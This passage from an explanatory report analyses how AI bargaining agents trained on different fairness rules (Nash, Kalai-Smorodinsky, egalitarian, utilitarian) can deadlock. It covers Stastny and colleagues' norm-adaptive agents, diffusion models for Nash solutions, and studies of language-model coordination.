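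Two results suggest that some of the learning was specific to the training conditions. The researchers trained one extra copy of the smallest model at ten times the original learning rate. It improved overall, but mostly against GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same model family as the training buyers. It scored 0.175 points higher against that buyer than against Claude Sonnet 5, while the gap for other versions of the same model was between 0.032 and 0.079. The sellers' gains were also weaker in used-car sales, which the researchers had kept out of training. Only two of the eight main gains there were clearly above zero, although with 128 negotiations per seller the test could easily have missed real gains.

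Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across kinds of negotiation in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately on six tasks, including Deal or No Deal, price haggling and scheduling, and tested each version on all six. Skills carried over between tasks with a similar structure, while some tasks with an unusual structure contributed nothing to the others. They also trained the model to write down what its partner wanted and what the partner would do next. Only accuracy in predicting the partner's next move was related to better results. This fits the demand game, where the agent needs to know whether the partner will demand 7 again and gains little from knowing why.

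Training a seller against buyers that give in easily can also make it greedy. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, the instructions tell both sides that any deal better than their minimum beats no deal. Like a partner that demands 3, a buyer that follows these instructions should accept a small share rather than walk away. The best response to enough such partners is to demand 7. All the study's buyers were frozen models that followed these instructions, so its results don't show what would happen if the buyers' companies trained them to hold out too.

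## Training toward a named bargaining solution

An agent trained with a partner population learns whatever demand earned the highest reward against the partners its developer collected. A developer can avoid that dependence by choosing a fairness rule first, calculating the agent's share under it, and training the agent to demand that share. Economists call such a rule a bargaining solution. It picks one split from any set of possible splits, based on what each side gets without a deal.

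### From a rule to a demand

The calculation needs four inputs:

1. The possible splits.
2. Each side's utility for every split, meaning a number for how much that side values it.
3. Each side's disagreement payoff.
4. The rule.

The bargaining solution specifies a payoff for each side, and the agent's own payoff becomes its training target. If the agent will face only one kind of bargain, the developer can reward it for demanding that payoff. If the bargains vary, the developer can show the agent many solved examples so that it learns to apply the solution to new bargains.

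An agent rewarded with the product of the two payoffs still responds to its partner, but a precomputed target doesn't depend on the partner. On the 3/5/7 pie, a rule that treats both sides alike sets the target at 5, so the agent gets the same results as an agent trained with other-play. The target can also serve as the fair share that an agent needs in order to refuse greedy demands at random.

### Four rules and four shares

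Suppose companies A and B divide 100 units and get nothing without a deal. Each unit is worth 1 to A and 2 to B, but B has no use for more than 60. If A takes *a* units, where *a* is at least 40, A's payoff is *a* and B's is 2(100 − *a*).

- The utilitarian rule maximizes the sum, a + 2(100 − a) = 200 − a. The sum falls as a rises, so A gets the minimum, 40.
- The Nash rule maximizes the product, a × 2(100 − a), which peaks at a = 50.
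- The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 100 for A and 120 for B. Setting a/100 equal to 2(100 − a)/120 gives a = 62.5.
- The egalitarian rule equalizes the gains. Setting a equal to 2(100 − a) gives a = 66.7.

| Rule | A's units | B's units | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 40 | 60 | 40 | 120 | 160 |
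| Nash | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 62.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 75 | 137.5 |
| Egalitarian | 66.7 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 133.3 |

Two agents that follow the same rule use the whole pie. The next table shows what happens for every combination of rules.

| A's rule and demand | B utilitarian (60) | B Nash (50) | B Kalai-Smorodinsky (37.5) | B egalitarian (33.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
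| Utilitarian (40) | Deal | 10 unclaimed | 22.5 unclaimed | 26.7 unclaimed |
| Nash (50) | Deadlock (110) | Deal | 12.5 unclaimed | 16.7 unclaimed |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky (62.5) | Deadlock (122.5) | Deadlock (112.5) | Deal | 4.2 unclaimed |
| Egalitarian (66.7) | Deadlock (126.7) | Deadlock (116.7) | Deadlock (104.2) | Deal |

The agents deadlock whenever each follows the rule that gives it more, and they waste units whenever each follows the rule that gives the other more. The loss from a deadlock hardly depends on how far apart the two rules are. The egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky shares differ by only 4.2 units, but the agents lose the whole pie when A follows the egalitarian rule and B follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

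Choosing a cautious demand doesn't solve the problem either. If A thinks B is equally likely to follow any of the four rules, its best choice is the utilitarian demand of 40, which always succeeds. By the same reasoning, B's best choice is the egalitarian demand of 33.3. Together these demands leave 26.7 units unclaimed, the most in the table.

### Where the rules agree

The game above differs from a symmetric one in two ways, and each change affects different rules. The table shows A's share.

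| Version of the game | Utilitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit is worth 1 to both sides | Any split | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B values each unit at 2 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 66.7 |
| B can't use more than 60 units | Any share from 40 to 100 | 50 | 62.5 | 50 |
| Both changes | 40 | 50 | 62.5 | 66.7 |

In the symmetric version, only the utilitarian rule leaves a tie. One fix is to choose the midpoint of the tied outcomes, which Kıbrıs (2008) mentions in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, a survey of bargaining theory. All four rules then give 50–50. The tie also disappears if each extra unit is worth less than the last. When each side's payoff is the square root of its units, the sum is 14.1 at 50–50 and 13.8 at 70–30, so the utilitarian rule chooses 50–50 without a tie-breaker.

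This agreement is general because swapping the two sides leaves a symmetric game unchanged. An impartial rule that picks a single outcome must therefore pick one that the swap also leaves unchanged, which means both sides get the same payoff.

### The axioms that separate the rules

Bargaining theorists defend a rule by listing properties a good rule should have, called axioms, and proving that only that rule has them all. Nash (1950) introduced this approach in *The Bargaining Problem* with four axioms: Pareto optimality, equal payoffs in symmetric problems, scale invariance, and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

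Scale invariance means that changing the units in which one side measures its utility doesn't change the split. A rule with this property doesn't need to compare one side's satisfaction with the other's. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack barter goods such as a book, a pen and a knife. The solution raises Bill's utility by 12 and Jack's by 5, but these gains can't be compared because the scales are arbitrary. In the table above, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky shares stay at 50 when B's units count double, while the other two shares change.

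Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that removing options nobody was going to choose doesn't change the split. Nash argued that if two people consider a deal fair, they should be willing to rule out other deals in advance, and doing so shouldn't change what is fair. B's limit of 60 units removes only splits in which B gets more than 60, so A's Nash share stays at 50. But A's Kalai-Smorodinsky share rises to 62.5 because the most B could get has fallen.

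Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) derived a different unique solution in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*. As Kıbrıs explains, they kept the first three of Nash's four axioms and replaced the fourth with monotonicity, which requires that neither side lose when new options appear, as long as the other side's best possible payoff stays the same.

Suppose the companies find a new way to run the project, worth 90 to A and 80 to B, and they can draw lots between options. Neither side's best possible payoff changes, but B's payoff under the Nash rule falls from 100 to 80, while under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule it rises from 75 to 91.2. A company whose agent follows the Nash rule could therefore have a reason to hide an improvement.

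Kalai's 1977 theorem, which Kıbrıs also presents, uses a stronger axiom, that adding options must never make either side worse off. Only the egalitarian rule satisfies this axiom together with symmetry, a weak form of Pareto optimality, and invariance to adding a constant to either side's payoffs. The rule is not scale invariant, so multiplying one side's payoffs by a positive constant can change which option it selects.

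| Axiom | Utilitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Yes, with a tie-breaker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale invariance | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| New options never hurt a side if the other's best payoff is unchanged | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| New options never hurt anyone | No | No | No | Yes |

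Stastny and colleagues describe the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule as monotonic in general, but it satisfies only the weaker form of monotonicity. If B finds a use for all 100 units, the set of options grows, but A's share falls from 62.5 to 50.

### The case for and against each rule

For a developer, the best argument for the Nash rule is that it can give the same split even if another developer describes the game differently. A's share was 50 in every version of the game above, so two developers could disagree about B's units or its limit and still produce compatible agents. Kıbrıs describes another argument, a 1986 result by Van Damme. Each side names a rule, and if the resulting demands conflict, neither side may receive more than it just asked for. The sides then apply their rules again to the smaller set of options. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both to name the Nash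 rule. In the 100-unit example, if A names Kalai-Smorodinsky and B names Nash, A's demand falls from 62.5 to 55.6, then 52.6, and approaches 50, while B's stays at 50. The procedure wouldn't settle every mismatch, since A would keep demanding 66.7 if it named the egalitarian rule. The main argument against the Nash rule is that improving the available options can make one side worse off.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule mostly avoids this problem without comparing the two sides' utilities. But it depends on each side's best possible outcome, which neither expects to get, so each side benefits from exaggerating how much it could use. B would gain 12.5 units by convincing A that it could use all 100.

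The egalitarian rule gives nobody a reason to suppress a good option. *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) extended the result to larger groups, showing that egalitarian solutions are the only monotonic ones that satisfy a few weak axioms. But like the inequity penalty, the egalitarian rule depends on the scale of each side's utility. If each unit were worth 4 to B instead of 2, A would get 80 units, and B would get fewer because it values them more.

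The utilitarian rule produces the largest total. If the companies bargained many times and swapped roles, each would average 80 per game, compared with 75 under the Nash rule and less under the others. In a single deal, though, the split doesn't depend on what each side could get without a deal. If A could earn 45 alone, a share of 40 would leave it worse off than no deal.

The utilitarian rule also depends on the units in which each side's utility is measured. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) rescale each side's utility to run from 0 to 1 before adding. They argue that the independence axiom must be dropped, because measuring how strongly someone prefers one option to another requires comparing both with further options. In the 100-unit example, their version still gives A 40, because one unit is 1/60 of the most B could get but only 1/100 of the most A could get.

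### What the developers must specify besides the rule

Two developers who choose the same rule can still build incompatible agents if they apply it to different inputs. Each row below uses the 100-unit example with one difference.

| What must match | Shared rule | A's assumption | B's assumption | Total demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility units | Egalitarian | A unit is worth 2 to B | A unit counts as 1 for both | 66.7 + 50 = 116.7 |
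| Disagreement point | Nash | A could earn 45 alone | A could earn nothing alone | 72.5 + 50 = 122.5 |
| Set of options | Kalai-Smorodinsky | B can use at most 60 | B can use all 100 | 62.5 + 50 = 112.5 |
| Private information | Nash | A's payoff is its number of units | A's payoff is the square root of its units | 50 + 60 = 110 |
| Rounding | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Halves round up | Halves round up | 63 + 38 = 101 |

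All five pairs deadlock. In the first four rows, each company makes the assumption that favors its own side. If the companies swapped assumptions, they would leave units unclaimed instead.

The same rule can be defined in different ways. For the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, Kıbrıs calculates each side's best payoff from only the deals that both sides prefer to no deal, while Stastny and colleagues use every outcome of the game. If A could earn 45 units alone, the first version gives A 72.5 units and the second gives it 71.3. If A used the first version and B used the second, they would together demand 101.2 units, more than the 100 available.

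The possible outcomes depend on whether the companies can pay each other. If payoffs are in dollars and payments are allowed, the companies can give B 60 units, for a total value of $160, and have B pay A $40, so that each gains $80. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all choose this outcome, and it is tied for best under the utilitarian rule. Nash likewise noted that his solution gives both sides equal money profits when money can change hands. Allowing payments would remove most of the disagreement between the rules, though B would get $80 instead of the $100 it gets under the Nash rule without payments.

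Private information is harder to handle because Nash's theory assumes that each side fully knows the other's preferences. In practice, an agent has to rely on reports, and people can lie about their preferences as well as their disagreement payoffs. Kıbrıs gives an example in which one side's share under the Nash rule falls from a half to a third if it admits that each extra gain matters less to it than the last. Both sides therefore do best by claiming that their payoffs rise in a straight line. When two sides divide a single good, this leads to an equal split, whatever their true preferences. Developers could remove this reason to lie by assuming straight-line payoffs from the start.

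Rounding matters whenever the items are indivisible. For example, nine identical items have two Nash solutions, 5–4 and 4–5, each with a product of 20. If each agent demands the split that favors it, they deadlock. *Proportional Nash solutions* notes that the Nash rule typically gives several answers when the set of options has such gaps. Nash closed the gaps by letting the sides draw lots, but separately trained agents would need to see the same draw and agree on what it means.

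### Models trained to produce fair splits

Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, built a diffusion model designed to target the Nash solution directly. A diffusion model starts from random numbers and removes noise in steps until it reaches an answer. This one takes a disagreement payoff, a budget and a priority weight for each side, and outputs a pair of utilities between 0 and 1.

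The model first learned to imitate the outcomes in its training data. In the second half of training, the researchers added a penalty for a low Nash product, for giving either side less than its disagreement payoff, and for leaving the region of possible outcomes. The same penalty steers the final steps of generating each answer. Steering from the first step worked much worse on artificial data.

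The data consisted of 25,000 artificial bargains with known solutions and two sets of human negotiations, Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo. In CaSiNo, people divided food, water and firewood for a camping trip. The main score, Nash efficiency, is the average Nash product of the model's answers divided by the average for the true solution.

| Method | Artificial bargains | CaSiNo | Deal or No Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
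| Network that imitates the recorded outcomes | 40.10% | 0.03% | 61.83% |
| Diffusion model without steering | 24.29% | 5.64% | 67.47% |
| Diffusion model with steering | 99.45% | 54.24% | 88.67% |

The steered model never gave a side less than its disagreement payoff, while the unsteered model did so in 6.1 percent of the artificial bargains. Singh and colleagues attribute the poor results of imitation to the human data, in which people often settle for much less than they could have had.

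High Nash efficiency doesn't guarantee compatible demands, because the Nash product changes little near its peak. In the 100-unit example, a 54–46 split scores about 99.4 percent, and a 67–33 split scores about 88 percent. Two agents that each scored 99.45 percent but erred in their own favor would together demand about 107 units and fail to agree. An 84–16 split scores about 54 percent, which was the model's average score on CaSiNo.

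The human results also have two weaknesses. The researchers chose the steering settings by their performance on the test data, which probably inflates the scores. They also assumed that the best possible outcomes lie on a quarter circle, whatever the items are. Dividing the steered model's average Nash product by its efficiency gives a benchmark of 0.50 for both human datasets. On a quarter circle with zero disagreement payoffs, the Nash solution always gives each side 0.71, for a product of 0.50. The target was therefore probably the same pair of equal payoffs in every human negotiation, regardless of who wanted which items.

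*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (Singh, 2026) uses a similar model but replaces the Nash rule with limits. Each side should get more than its minimum and at least a proportional share, and the two utilities should differ by no more than 0.15. The model also uses the negotiators' conversation to infer what they want. On artificial data and the same two human datasets, at least 99.7 percent of its proposals gave both sides more than their minimum. Its shortfalls from the proportional share were up to 70 times smaller than the Nash solution's, and its welfare was at most 3 percent lower. Imposing the limits without a trained model failed on both human datasets.

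These limits allow a range of outcomes. When the sides value different items, utilities of 0.80 and 0.65 can meet all three limits, and so can 0.65 and 0.80, so two agents that each aimed for 0.80 could claim the same item. The model also proposes utilities, which someone must then convert into a division of items. Singh notes that the nearest real division can leave a side below its minimum, although this effect was negligible in the tests when both minimums were zero.

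Neither study reports testing its model against a partner that follows a different rule. Both models propose payoffs for the two sides, as a mediator would, and are scored on those proposals. Singh's misrepresentation experiment comes closest, but it tests whether the model can use informative signals in the conversation, not how a partner would respond to a proposal it considers unfair.

Stastny and colleagues ran such a test with tit-for-tat agents whose cooperative policy maximizes a chosen welfare function. Losses were large between agents with different welfare functions, and there was a mild loss even between separately trained agents with the same one. Each agent also knew its partner's exact rewards, an advantage that competing companies would lack.

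## Agents that can switch between fairness rules

A company that trains its bargaining agent on one fairness rule risks a deadlock if the other company chose a different rule. It could instead train the agent on several rules and let it switch after seeing how its partner plays. Stastny and colleagues described the problem in 2021 and tested this remedy.

### When both sides have a principle

"Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI" defines a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the developers rank differently. Normative disagreement occurs when developers separately train agents on inconsistent welfare functions. The paper's simplest example is a repeated, asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which the players get (4, 1) if they both choose the first activity and (2, 2) if they both choose the second. The first activity has the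 higher total payoff, while the second gives the worse-off player more. A player who insists on the first activity may therefore be greedy, or may sincerely follow the utilitarian rule of maximizing the total.

Under this definition, a norm has three parts: policies that comply with it, a test for whether the partner has deviated, and a punishment. In repeated Bach or Stravinsky, one norm is that both players always choose the first activity and respond to any deviation by choosing it again, which leaves the deviator with nothing. A norm-adaptive policy chooses between at least two norms based on what has happened so far.

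This definition is broad enough that it arguably covers the agent with memory that demands 5 from fair partners and 3 from stubborn ones. The two designs differ in which rules the developer allows. On the 3/5/7 pie, every impartial rule that picks a single split picks 5–5, so an agent limited to such rules has no other split to switch to and never yields to a demand of 7. Switching matters when the positions are unequal. If Company B invested more in the project, A's developer might allow both the equal split and a split in proportion to investment, which gives B 7. A's agent would then yield to a demand of 7.

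### Four games and two training methods

Stastny and colleagues used two games with a single cooperative outcome and two in which reasonable rules conflict.

| Game | Rewards cheating a cooperative partner | Fair rules disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Yes | No |
| Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

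In the new asymmetric Coin Game, a red and a blue player move around a grid where two coins appear at a time. Both players must step onto the Cooperation coin together to collect it, and it is worth more to one of them. Only the player whose color matches the Disagreement coin can collect it. The players' total reward is highest if they always collect the Cooperation coin. A rule that accounts for equality also lets the player who gains less from the Cooperation coin sometimes take a Disagreement coin without retaliation.

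One training method was LOLA, which anticipates the partner's next learning step and has no explicit welfare function. The other was a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat whose cooperative policy maximizes a welfare function that the developer chooses. The study used the plain sum of payoffs and an inequity-averse function that subtracts a penalty for the gap between the players' running totals. Unlike the original algorithm, this version punishes a partner by minimizing the partner's reward instead of playing selfishly. It also differs from the original by comparing immediate rewards to measure cheating, because long simulations falsely detected cheating too often.

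### Self-play against cross-play

Agents kept cooperating in cross-play in the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game. The failures already described occurred only in the two bargaining games, where they were mild when agents shared a welfare function and severe when their welfare functions differed.

The clearest figures come from an earlier version of the project, the March 2021 working draft *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues trained 40 pairs of agents per method on repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. The table gives average payoffs per round.

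| Agents | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, from different runs | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Both utilitarian, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both utilitarian, from different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both inequity-averse, trained together | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both inequity-averse, from different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One utilitarian, one inequity-averse | 0.00 | 0.00 |

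LOLA agents lost half their combined payoff when they met partners from other runs. Nearly every pair had settled near (4, 1), (3, 1.5) or (2, 2), which are the best outcomes under the sum, the Nash product and the inequity-averse function, respectively. A developer who uses LOLA therefore gets a fairness rule without choosing it, and a new random seed can produce a different one.

The tit-for-tat agents with different rules earned nothing. As with demands of 5 and 7, neither agent gains anything, so neither punishes the other and both repeat their choices. In the asymmetric Coin Game, the algorithm makes the opposite mistake. A partner gains by taking a Disagreement coin, so a utilitarian agent treats this as cheating and punishes it, even if the partner is following an impartial rule.

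Some training runs that rewarded the sum of payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky ended in the egalitarian outcome instead. Stastny and colleagues discarded these runs, which makes their comparison cleaner than a real developer's would be. A company that didn't check its runs could deploy an agent that follows a rule it didn't intend. LOLA also produced mostly egalitarian agents in the asymmetric Coin Game, so the agents in its "utilitarian" group there were only a little closer to the utilitarian outcome. The tit-for-tat results are better evidence about what happens when rules differ.

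### The switching algorithm

The adaptive version takes a set of welfare functions instead of one.

1. The developer lists the welfare functions that the agent may follow. The agent needs a cooperative policy for each, and a punishment policy.
2. The agent starts with one function, chosen at random or by a preference order.
3. If the partner departs from the current rule, the agent checks whether it is following a different welfare function. If it is, the agent draws a new function from its list.
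4. If the partner's behavior amounts to defection instead, the agent punishes it as ordinary tit-for-tat would.

Suppose two agents in Bach or Stravinsky both accept the utilitarian and inequity-averse functions but start with different ones. They mismatch in the first round, then both draw again with even odds, so they match half the time. If each notices a mismatch after one round, they lose two rounds to mismatches on average. Over 20 rounds, their average payoffs would be about 2.7 and 1.35 per round, compared with 3 and 1.5 if they had flipped a shared coin at the start. In the study's experiments on this game, pairs whose lists of accepted functions overlapped also came close to the best achievable payoffs, and coordination failed only when the lists had no function in common.

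Suppose A's agent accepts both 5–5 and the investment-based split on the 3/5/7 pie, and starts with 5–5. Against a partner that always demands 7, it wastes two rounds on average before it draws the other rule. Over ten rounds it earns 24 units and its partner earns 56, whereas a partner that demands 5 gets 50. The agent that remembers partners and concedes at once earns slightly more against the partner that always demands 7, with 27 units, but that partner earns 63.

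### Scores in the asymmetric Coin Game

The study scored each pair by whichever welfare function rated its play highest, so a pair gets the maximum score for reaching the best outcome under either rule. A deadlock with perfect punishment scores zero. Rows show player 1's accepted rules and columns show player 2's.

| Player 1 accepts | Player 2: utilitarian | Player 2: inequity-averse | Player 2: both |
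|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A utilitarian player 1 and an inequity-averse player 2 score 0.12, compared with 0.92 when the two rules swap seats. The study doesn't explain the difference, but the design of the game suggests a reason. If the Cooperation coin favors player 1, as the first activity does in Bach or Stravinsky, an inequity-averse player 2 takes Disagreement coins to catch up, and a utilitarian player 1 punishes it. With the seats swapped, player 2 is utilitarian and never takes those coins, though player 1 would have allowed it to. Each agent then asks for less than its partner is willing to give. This also happens in a demand game when each side follows the rule that favors the other, but there the agents leave units unclaimed, while here they lose little.

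Agreement between language models also depends on which side has which objective. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), language-model agents bargain over road space for autonomous and human-driven vehicles. The two sides agreed in 83.70 percent of trials when only the autonomous side had a fairness objective, compared with 54.81 percent when only the human-driven side did. Taking traffic knowledge away from the agents shrank the gap from about 29 percentage points to 16. A cross-play test that puts each agent on only one side can therefore make two rules look compatible when they aren't.

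Agents that can switch between fairness rules recover most of the score lost when the players' rules conflict. Against an inequity-averse player 2, a player 1 that accepts both rules scores 0.91 instead of 0.12. When player 2 is flexible instead and player 1 is strictly utilitarian, the score rises only to 0.69, perhaps because player 2 sometimes starts with the wrong rule and player 1 punishes it before it switches.

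Stastny and colleagues argue that adding rules to an agent's list never makes either player worse off, as long as the agent's original rule stays on the list. The scores give some reason to doubt this for learned agents. Two strict utilitarians score 0.82, but the score falls to 0.69 if player 2 also accepts the inequity-averse rule. Two strict inequity-averse agents score 0.95, and making player 1 flexible lowers that to 0.91. These are joint scores, not individual payoffs, and they have no error bars, so the drops may be noise. They may also happen because an agent wrongly concludes that its partner follows a different rule.

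The scoring method also doesn't show which agent got its preferred rule. A flexible agent that always ends up following its partner's favorite rule scores high, because that outcome is best under one of the two functions.

All of this evidence comes from two small games. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) provides a larger test bed, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. It constructs a position in which two players border the same neutral province, and proves that giving the province to either player is an efficient equilibrium, with each player preferring the one in which it gets the province.

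### Why flexible agents lose to inflexible ones

An agent that accepts both rules will end up following the inequity-averse one if its partner accepts nothing else, so the agent that won't switch determines which rule the pair follows.

In a draft paper, Stastny and colleagues analyzed this with a simple protocol. Before playing Bach or Stravinsky, each agent announces the welfare functions it accepts. If the lists overlap, the agents draw a function at random from the overlap. Otherwise each falls back on a default policy, and they deadlock. The table leaves out lists that contain only the function a player likes less, since accepting both is always at least as good.

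| | Player 2 accepts only inequity-averse | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 accepts only utilitarian | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 accepts both | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

It is not an equilibrium for both players to be flexible. Player 1 can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by dropping the inequity-averse rule, and player 2 can raise its payoff from 1.5 to 2 by dropping the utilitarian rule. If both drop a rule, they get nothing, so the protocol has turned a disagreement about fairness into a game of Chicken over who will be flexible.

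Player 1 does better by being flexible if more than a third of its partners are inflexible, and the same is true for player 2. Insisting is therefore most tempting when most other developers have built flexible agents. If each side insists exactly a third of the time, neither gains by changing, and one meeting in nine ends in deadlock.

This drawback comes from the conflict of interest, not from switching itself. The draft applies the same protocol to a game in which both players earn 1 for matching on either option. Accepting both options is a dominant strategy in that game because neither player cares which one they match on.

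### The bound and its proof

Stastny and colleagues also argue formally that no better algorithm can remove the trade-off. Suppose two welfare functions, X and Y, each have an equilibrium that maximizes them, and player 1 plays its part of the X equilibrium while player 2 plays its part of the Y equilibrium. Stastny and colleagues claim that each player then gets at most the smaller of what it would get if both followed X and what it would get if both followed Y. Their reason is that both profiles are equilibria.

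The equilibrium condition implies only that when player 1 follows X and player 2 follows Y, each player gets at most what it would get if both followed the other player's rule. If both followed X, player 2 couldn't gain by switching alone to its Y policy, so it gets at most its payoff under X. Similarly, if both followed Y, player 1 couldn't gain by switching alone to its X policy, so it gets at most its payoff under Y. These limits equal the smaller of each player's payoffs under X and Y only if each player follows the rule it prefers.

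The stated bound can fail otherwise. Here is a one-shot game, constructed to show this, in which each player chooses between two policies.

| | Player 2: egalitarian policy | Player 2: utilitarian policy |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: utilitarian policy | 2, 1.5 | 1, 5 |
| Player 1: egalitarian policy | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

Two utilitarian policies form an equilibrium with payoffs (1, 5), which have the largest sum. Two egalitarian policies form another with payoffs (3, 2), which are best for the worse-off player. If player 1 is utilitarian and player 2 is egalitarian, each follows the rule that is worse for itself, and they earn 2 and 1.5. The stated bound fails here because it would cap player 1's payoff at 1. The weaker cap, 3 for player 1 and 5 for player 2, holds. This gap in the proof only slightly weakens the main argument, which concerns companies that each favor the rule that suits them.

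The demand game illustrates the corrected bound. Suppose A's agent considers a 5–5 split fair, while B's agent considers it fair for A to get 3 and B to get 7. If A's agent can't be exploited, B gets at most 5 from it. If B's agent can't be exploited, A gets at most 3 from it. Together they collect at most 8 of the 10 units, however well they communicate. To collect more than 8, at least one agent must give its partner more than its own rule allows. Under Stuart Armstrong's proposal, each player gets what the other considers fair for it, so together they collect exactly 8.

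In Bach or Stravinsky, if each player insists on its favorite rule, the limit is 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. They could reach it by spending a third of the rounds together on each activity and choosing different activities in the rest.

Agents can do far worse than the limit. Stastny and colleagues prove that in a broad class of repeated games, some of the best policies under two different rules end up punishing each other forever. Each policy follows its own rule until the partner's action departs from it, then permanently switches to the action that minimizes the partner's best possible payoff. In Bach or Stravinsky, player 1 punishes by always choosing the first activity and player 2 by always choosing the second, so both earn nothing from then on. The proof shows that such policies exist, not that training usually finds them. But the tit-for-tat agents also earned zero, so training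 can produce the same result without any intent to punish.

### Uneven odds

One response is to let agents draw some rules more often than others. An agent with a long list could favor the rules that partners are most likely to follow, which would speed up the search. It could also favor the rules it prefers.

Suppose each agent in Bach or Stravinsky accepts both rules and redraws after every mismatch. An even agent picks each rule half the time, while a leaning agent picks its favorite nine times in ten. The table gives average payoffs per round over 20 rounds, again assuming that agents notice a mismatch at once. (The figures are arithmetic on the published payoffs.)

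| | Player 2 even | Player 2 leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 even | 2.85, 1.43 | 2.09, 1.81 |
| Player 1 leaning | 3.61, 1.05 | 2.33, 1.16 |

Each player does better by leaning, whatever the other does, but both earn less when both lean than when neither does. Two leaning agents still settle on each rule equally often, but they waste about 4.5 rounds before agreeing instead of 1. Players also have an incentive to lean further than nine in ten. Against a leaning player 2, a player 1 that never draws the inequity-averse rule would average 2.42. With unequal odds, the players disagree about how often to follow each rule instead of which rule to follow, as the draft also notes.

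### Limits on how far an agent will move

A developer can cap the losses by keeping the list of rules short. Suppose B's agent prefers the Nash rule in the earlier 100-unit example, where A received 50, 62.5 or 66.7 units, depending on the rule.

| B's agent accepts | Most that A can take | Exploitability in units | Rules for A that still cause deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 | 0 | Kalai-Smorodinsky, egalitarian |
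| Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky | 62.5 | 12.5 | Egalitarian |
| Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky, egalitarian | 66.7 | 16.7 | None |

Each fairness rule that B's developer adds removes one source of deadlock, but it also raises the amount that a greedy partner can take by pretending to believe in that rule. B judges behavior, so it can't tell a sincere egalitarian from an opportunist. A partner that demands 80 units still gets nothing, because that demand fits none of B's rules. An agent that simply best-responds would accept the remaining 20.

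The agent could also follow its partner's rule only some of the time, which is random refusal applied to rules instead of demands. In Bach or Stravinsky, an inequity-averse player 2 counts 2 per round as player 1's fair payoff. If player 2 goes along with the first activity in slightly fewer than half the rounds, a player 1 that never switches averages just under 2, so it gains nothing by insisting. Player 2 averages just under 0.5, compared with 1 if it always gave way. Stastny and colleagues didn't test this combination.

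However many welfare functions an agent can choose from, it can still misjudge a partner when the two disagree about facts. If B's agent follows the Nash rule but counts an outside offer that A's agent doesn't know about, its demand won't match what A's agent calculates under the same rule. A's agent may then classify an honest partner as a cheat and punish it.

### Agents that discuss principles

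Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents that can deliberate about which principles to use, for example by debating the axioms behind each bargaining solution. Language models make this idea easier to try, though the evidence so far is indirect.

Language models vary widely in how well they coordinate without discussion. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 chose its own favorite option in every round of repeated Bach or Stravinsky, a game where people typically take turns. Prompting the model to predict the other player's move before choosing improved coordination significantly. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), four models played a repeated version of the same game. By the last rounds, Claude 3.5 was coordinating almost perfectly, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Newer models have replaced all of these,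 but their differences suggest that how readily a model compromises depends on how its developer trained it.

Letting agents exchange messages doesn't reliably help them coordinate. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that messages consistently improved coordination in the prisoner's dilemma but reduced it in the Bach or Stravinsky game, though the second result came from fewer runs. One possible reason is that messages in a bargaining problem let each player announce that it won't give way, which is the winning strategy against a flexible partner.

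Language models may also settle on a rule too quickly. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) studied negotiations over shared resources for projects with different needs. The two agents requested identical amounts in 12.5 percent of rounds, and about half of those rounds had suboptimal outcomes. The agents had skipped the conversation that would have revealed who needed what. An equal split is a good compromise when two agents would otherwise deadlock, but it wastes value when their needs differ.

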